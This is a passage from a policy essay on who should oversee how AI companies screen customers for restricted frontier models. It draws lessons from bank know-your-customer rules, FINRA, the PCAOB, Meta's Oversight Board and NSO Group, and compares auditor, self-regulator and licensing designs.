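| Accrediting auditors | A company can hire a friendly or unqualified one | A body that earns more by accrediting more |
| Inspecting auditors | Careless audits look the same as careful ones | The auditors themselves |
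| Hearing appeals | Later applicants benefit, but earlier mistakes stand | Anyone who made or advised on the refusal |
| Receiving incident reports | Attacks are never linked to approved accounts | A body that punishes people for what they report |
| Enforcing corrections | The same finding returns every year | A body the company can stop funding |
| Hearing foreign users | Mistakes abroad go unnoticed | An agency that uses access as a bargaining chip |

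One body can accredit auditors and inspect them without much difficulty. It is riskier for one body to both collect incident reports and impose penalties. American aviation regulators asked NASA to collect pilots' safety reports in 1976 because pilots might not confide in the agency that could suspend their licences. An agency responsible for security is also a poor choice to hear appeals. It gets blamed for every attacker it admits but never for a good applicant it refuses, so it will tend to reject appeals.

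### Banks and their unwanted customers

Banks have carried out know-your-customer checks under state supervision for decades. American banks must verify customers' identities, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones to the Treasury. Examiners inspect the banks and can penalise poor checks even if no crime has been found.

Inspection doesn't guarantee that a company's checks work. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. The authorities acted late, but they could impose an outside monitor on the bank, which nobody can currently do to a vendor access programme.

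Banks are cautious because they face heavy penalties for accepting criminals as customers and almost none for refusing honest people. Eight British banks told a parliamentary committee that they closed about 140,000 small-business accounts in 2023, or 2.7% of the total. Many closures had ordinary causes, such as inactivity, so the figure is not a count of mistakes. The same incentive affects reporting. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could follow up individually.

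Britain has partly corrected this. A small firm can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which the industry funds, and the decision binds the bank if the firm accepts it. The ombudsman may award compensation without making the bank take the customer back. For contracts made since late April 2026, banks must also give 90 days' notice and reasons before closing an account, except in cases such as suspected crime.

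AI applicants need an ombudsman more than bank customers do, because a firm that one bank rejects can usually try another, while a firm refused Mythos may find no equivalent model. The AI company's regulator also needs better access to evidence of use, because an exploit leaves no trail if the customer's data exemption means that nobody kept the logs, whereas investigators can trace money for years.

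### FINRA and its route of appeal

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by the industry, that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) reports that FINRA has more than 3,300 member firms.

A firm accused of breaking the rules gets a hearing before a panel of three, two of them from the industry. It can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions* says that a panel's sanction isn't enforced during an appeal to the council. BIS, by contrast, normally keeps a licence denial in force during an appeal.

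The route sometimes works, though slowly. In 2016 a panel fined one brokerage $1.5 million and barred a man named Hurry from the industry for life, and the council upheld this in 2018. In 2021, five years after the panel's decision, the SEC's commissioners found, by five votes to none, that the council had applied legal standards incorrectly and failed to explain itself clearly, according to The Wealth Advisor. A security-testing firm could not wait that long for access to a model that will be obsolete within months.

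FINRA disciplines many people but rarely expels a firm. According to its *Key Statistics*, it brought 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, barred 182 people and expelled four firms. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports a law firm's analysis that used a narrower count and found that actions fell 22% in 2025, while fines and other payments rose 77% to $154 million. Neither trend shows whether brokers behaved better.

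The SEC opened 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. GAO had to leave the findings out of its public report because the SEC considered them sensitive. Outsiders therefore know that the SEC supervises this self-regulator, but they have little evidence of how well it does so.

A court has also limited what such a body may do alone. FINRA expelled Alpine Securities for violating a cease-and-desist order, and the expulsion took effect before any SEC review (Yale Journal on Regulation). In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held that letting the expulsion take effect before SEC review was probably unconstitutional. The law firm Katten quotes the court's reasoning that a private body with a regulatory role needs a government actor to supervise it. The ruling is narrow, since FINRA can still enforce an expulsion once the SEC has affirmed it (Sidley,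 2024).

FINRA has thousands of members, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Expelling one from an AI version of FINRA would therefore have significant economic effects, and each member's vote would count for a great deal. FINRA's disciplinary appeals are also for the firms it regulates. An AI version that copied this system would let Anthropic appeal against a penalty for bad screening but give the twelve-person firm no way to appeal against being screened out.

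### The board that inspects auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron and its auditor collapsed. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The PCAOB registers the auditors, inspects samples of their work and can fine or suspend them. Fees from public companies and brokerages fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget.

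PCAOB inspectors found significant deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The rates at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still 34% and 33%. A deficiency generally means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates don't describe all audits.

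CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce the fall from 20% to 8% about once in 14,000 times, and considers three other explanations: better auditing, a change in how inspectors work, or more lenient regulators. Ellis (2026) reports that the PCAOB's leadership was replaced and its budget cut over the past year, under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. That doesn't prove inspectors became more lenient, but the published rates can't rule it out. An inspector of AI auditors would need to publish its methods and keep some of them constant, or its results would be just as hard to interpret after a change of government.

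The law stops the board from publishing its criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months, according to a PCAOB (2026) report on KPMG. In March, the board published more of its report on one firm for this reason. The threat of publication gives auditors a reason to fix problems quickly, but their clients may rely on a firm for a year without knowing about the faults the board found.

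Inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle with the SEC. An AI company that learned which 300 files an auditor would open could prepare them in advance, so the same rules on leaks and job changes would have to cover both auditors and their inspectors.

AI auditing has few of the agreed standards that accounting had. Accountants had settled most of the rules for measuring revenue long before 2002, but there is no agreement on what makes a security-testing firm trustworthy. An AI inspector set up tomorrow would therefore have few rules to check audits against.

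### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. It put $130 million into a separate trust to pay for the board and added $150 million in 2022. If Meta dislikes a ruling, it can't withhold money already in the trust. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

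The board has acted independently, overturning Meta in most of the twelve cases it decided in 2022. But users sent it almost 1.3 million appeals that year, so it decided only about one in 100,000. And when Meta ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech in January 2025, the board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* adds that no company besides Meta has joined the board.

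Appeals against AI access decisions would be much easier to manage. In the invented example of 10,000 applicants, the company refused about 509. If all of them appealed and each appeal took four hours, one full-time reviewer could decide them in about a year, and six could do it in two months. A board of that size could hear every appeal, but a trust that funded it could run out of money, and the company would still decide whether to add more.

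### NSO Group: approved twice

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages. NSO sold it only to governments and vetted them first. Each export also needed a licence from Israel's defence ministry. In 2021 NSO said it had turned down more than $300 million of business on human rights grounds and cut off five customers since 2016.

Abuses continued under both checks. In 2021, Amnesty International's laboratory examined 67 phones whose numbers appeared on a leaked list and found traces of successful or attempted Pegasus attacks on 37. The next year, Citizen Lab and Access Now reported that Pegasus had infected the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. NSO disputed what the list was and said it did not operate the software for its customers.

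Both NSO and the ministry mainly judged the buyer before the sale. NSO said it couldn't see whom its customers were targeting unless it investigated and obtained their logs. No outside inspector regularly checked a sample of the targets, and foreign victims, such as a Salvadoran journalist, had no institution in either country to tell. The ministry's second approval didn't help, because the licensing officials had interests of their own. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had used Pegasus licences to win diplomatic support.

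Outside institutions took years to correct NSO's conduct. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users, and the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. A judge then reduced the award to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. Few victims have the resources that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has to pursue such a case.

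Anthropic is in a better position than NSO because it hosts its models and can usually inspect requests. It loses much of that advantage when a customer keeps its own records. Anthropic and the US government jointly review Specialized Access, which amounts to the same two approvals that Pegasus had, one from the company and one from a government. If a government agency became an abusive user, neither reviewer would be well placed to say so.

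### Three possible designs

One of several ways to divide the functions is to have private auditors do the inspections and a public regulator oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, with deep access to companies' confidential information. To stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, the regulator could assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on the companies. This would be stricter than the arrangement in accounting.

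A second design is a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded one in July with a board of independent technical experts, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The administration circulated a draft order for such a body, but the order later stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

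*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the fullest plan. Any developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join the body. Developers would elect some of its governors, but independent governors would outnumber the developer-elected ones by two or three, and a new independent would need majority support from both groups. The supervising agency could veto candidates, and every rule would need its approval. If the agency asked for a rule and got an inadequate one, it could write its own.

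The third design requires the AI company itself to hold a state licence, with proper customer screening as one of the conditions. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act covers part of this design. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The framework isn't yet a bill, and its reported terms don't cover which customers a company admits, so delegated screening would have to be added.

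| | Private auditors under a regulator | Self-regulatory body | State licensing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes admission standards | The regulator | The body, with its supervisor's approval | The agency |
| Who pays | AI companies, through a levy | In Thomas's plan, computing providers, who pass the cost on | Licence holders |
| Who appoints | Elected politicians choose the regulator's board | Developers and independent governors, subject to a veto | Elected politicians choose its head |
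| Compulsory access | Decision logs, files, account lists and staff | The same, as a duty of membership | Whatever the licence requires |
| Who hears a refused customer | A separate tribunal | Nobody, unless the statute adds it | The agency, or preferably a tribunal |
| Likeliest failure | Lenient audits | Rules that suit the members | Political control of access |

All three need legislation to make access to the files compulsory. Thomas suggests that the president could start a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act and make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Cloud companies could also apply pressure. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* points out that a developer refused by Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose its main sales channels. But it would be odd to make Amazon and Google enforce admission rules for Mythos when both were among the first to receive it.

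Congress may be more willing to act next year, after Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, that would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The changes it lists do not include audits of customer screening.

### Objections and replies

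Companies can capture any of these institutions, meaning that they steer it towards their own interests. Self-regulators in finance have long faced this charge, and critics have called them "an administrative state inside the administrative state", as Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes before defending a self-regulator for AI. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* replies that technology companies already shape policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process would at least give outsiders a role. This is a fair reason to prefer a self-regulator to doing nothing, but a weaker reason to prefer it to the first design, where companies would have no seats on the body that writes the standards.

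Capture by politicians is harder to prevent. Thomas argues that because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one supervisor over another. He relies on the private board for independence and would place the supervisor in the Commerce Department, building it around the model-testing centre CAISI. What happened at the PCAOB gives his argument some support. However, Commerce sent the June letter. If it also supervised admission standards, it could use its veto to obtain much of what previously required a directive.

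Licensing concentrates this risk most, and it also depends on the agency checking the work it delegates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators partly blamed that arrangement. If an agency delegated customer screening without reading the files, it would have all the power of the third design but know little more than the public.

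The cost depends mainly on what the staff have to do. Thomas budgets about $1 million a year for each senior AI engineer, so fifty would cost $50 million, a tenth of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the Illinois audit law covers. A body that only inspects admissions would need a few engineers to look at monitoring, but most of its staff would be people who can read a contract or telephone a clinic, and they earn much less than the engineers. Spreading the bill across the industry also keeps it from falling on the smallest company.

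Delay is a serious objection to approving each customer in advance, as export licensing shows. Audits avoid this problem because they review decisions after companies make them. An agency could also avoid it by approving a company's screening procedure once and letting the company process applicants at its normal speed. Appeals take time, so they should have a deadline of perhaps two weeks, with a faster route for existing customers who lose access in the middle of a job.

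New rules may protect large companies from small ones. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety to lobby for a regulatory "moat", according to Baker Botts. Thomas would have the supervisor, rather than the members, set the threshold for who must join, because incumbents would set it to suit themselves. Rules can also favour large customers over small ones. A standard that required five expensive certificates would suit a global security vendor but exclude a twelve-person firm, so whoever drafts it needs to consult small applicants.

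If audits were compulsory only for companies that run a vendor access programme, a company could avoid the expense by selling its model to everyone. The duty to be audited should therefore depend on what the model can do, so that a company that restricts nothing also has to justify that choice.

The first design seems to fit admissions best. Checking files against a standard is close to what auditors already do, and the regulator would not have to decide individual applications. This design would still need a separate tribunal for refused customers and an incident office that can't fine the people who report to it. The Cato Institute describes a self-regulatory model for AI that also uses accredited evaluators, so the first two designs could be combined if Congress prefers a self-regulatory body like FINRA.

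Outsiders could start with a smaller institution, such as the independent foundation that *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands. It would publish judgements on AI organisations' answers about who controls them. It would have no power to stop anything, and it would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund took part. The foundation could publicise a company's refusal to explain its admissions decisions, but it couldn't judge those decisions without seeing the files.

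### Tiers set by an outside body

Companies now decide both how many access tiers to have and who belongs in each. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give the first decision, and oversight of the second, to public bodies such as national AI safety institutes. They propose three tiers:

- learning, with deliberately limited models that anybody can use anonymously
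- exploration, for researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises
- frontier, for vetted organisations and purposes, with full logging and no downloadable weights

Assessors would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the fields it is used in, and its declared purpose and safety record. Each model would go in the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates, so a company couldn't put a Mythos-class model in the learning tier by calling it educational. An international standards body would publish the criteria, the evidence required and the conditions of access.

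This would stop a company from changing its tiers overnight, and the proposal requires access for auditors in the upper two. But it is more precise about how to classify models than about how to classify people. Access to the frontier tier depends on "legitimate need" and organisational responsibility, and two reviewers could disagree about what these mean as much as they could about OpenAI's present criteria. A national institute also can't order a developer in another country not to publish comparable weights.

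### Guarantees for allied countries

Several writers responded to the June shutdown by asking what allies could secure in advance. Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiated guarantees of access first in their proposed strategy. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia Shouldn’t Try to Build Its Own Frontier AI* similarly argues that Australia can't afford to compete at the frontier and should concentrate on influencing how the United States shares its models. The European parliamentarian Aura Salla, quoted in CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, would rather Europe built its own frontier AI.

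A useful guarantee could be fairly modest, with 90 days' notice before a country loses a model, written reasons, and continued service for hospitals and utilities while they find a replacement. The US government would insist on an exception for emergencies, which could expire after two weeks unless US officials explained to the ally's government why they still needed it.

Washington seems unlikely to agree to such a guarantee, because it would give up some influence. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration treats frontier models as a means of American influence and no longer considers shared values enough to qualify for access. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that capabilities and terms will vary by partner, but adds that this leverage lasts only while American models are clearly better and the terms are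 credible enough for allies to stay. Open-weight models are a few months behind, so the United States may gain more from a reliable promise than from a threat that weakens each year.

An AI company can't give this guarantee alone, since a government order would override it. It could promise what it controls, such as advance notice of its own decisions and a right for foreign customers to use the same appeals tribunal as Americans. Thomas would keep foreign AI developers from voting on American rules, for security reasons that seem sound. Those reasons don't apply to a Portuguese water company that only wants its application reconsidered.

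Governments could help with the checking. Thomas and Google see reciprocity as the long-term answer for foreign models, with each country testing its own developers' models and accepting the others' approvals. A similar arrangement for customers would let Portugal's cybersecurity agency confirm that the water company exists, runs the systems it describes and employs the people it names. An American reviewer would struggle to establish that from a scanned registration document. But the customers who abused Pegasus were governments, and a ministry with the same intentions would vouch for its own police. The agency's confirmation should therefore count as evidence of who the applicant is, while the company and its auditor keep checking what the applicant does with the model.
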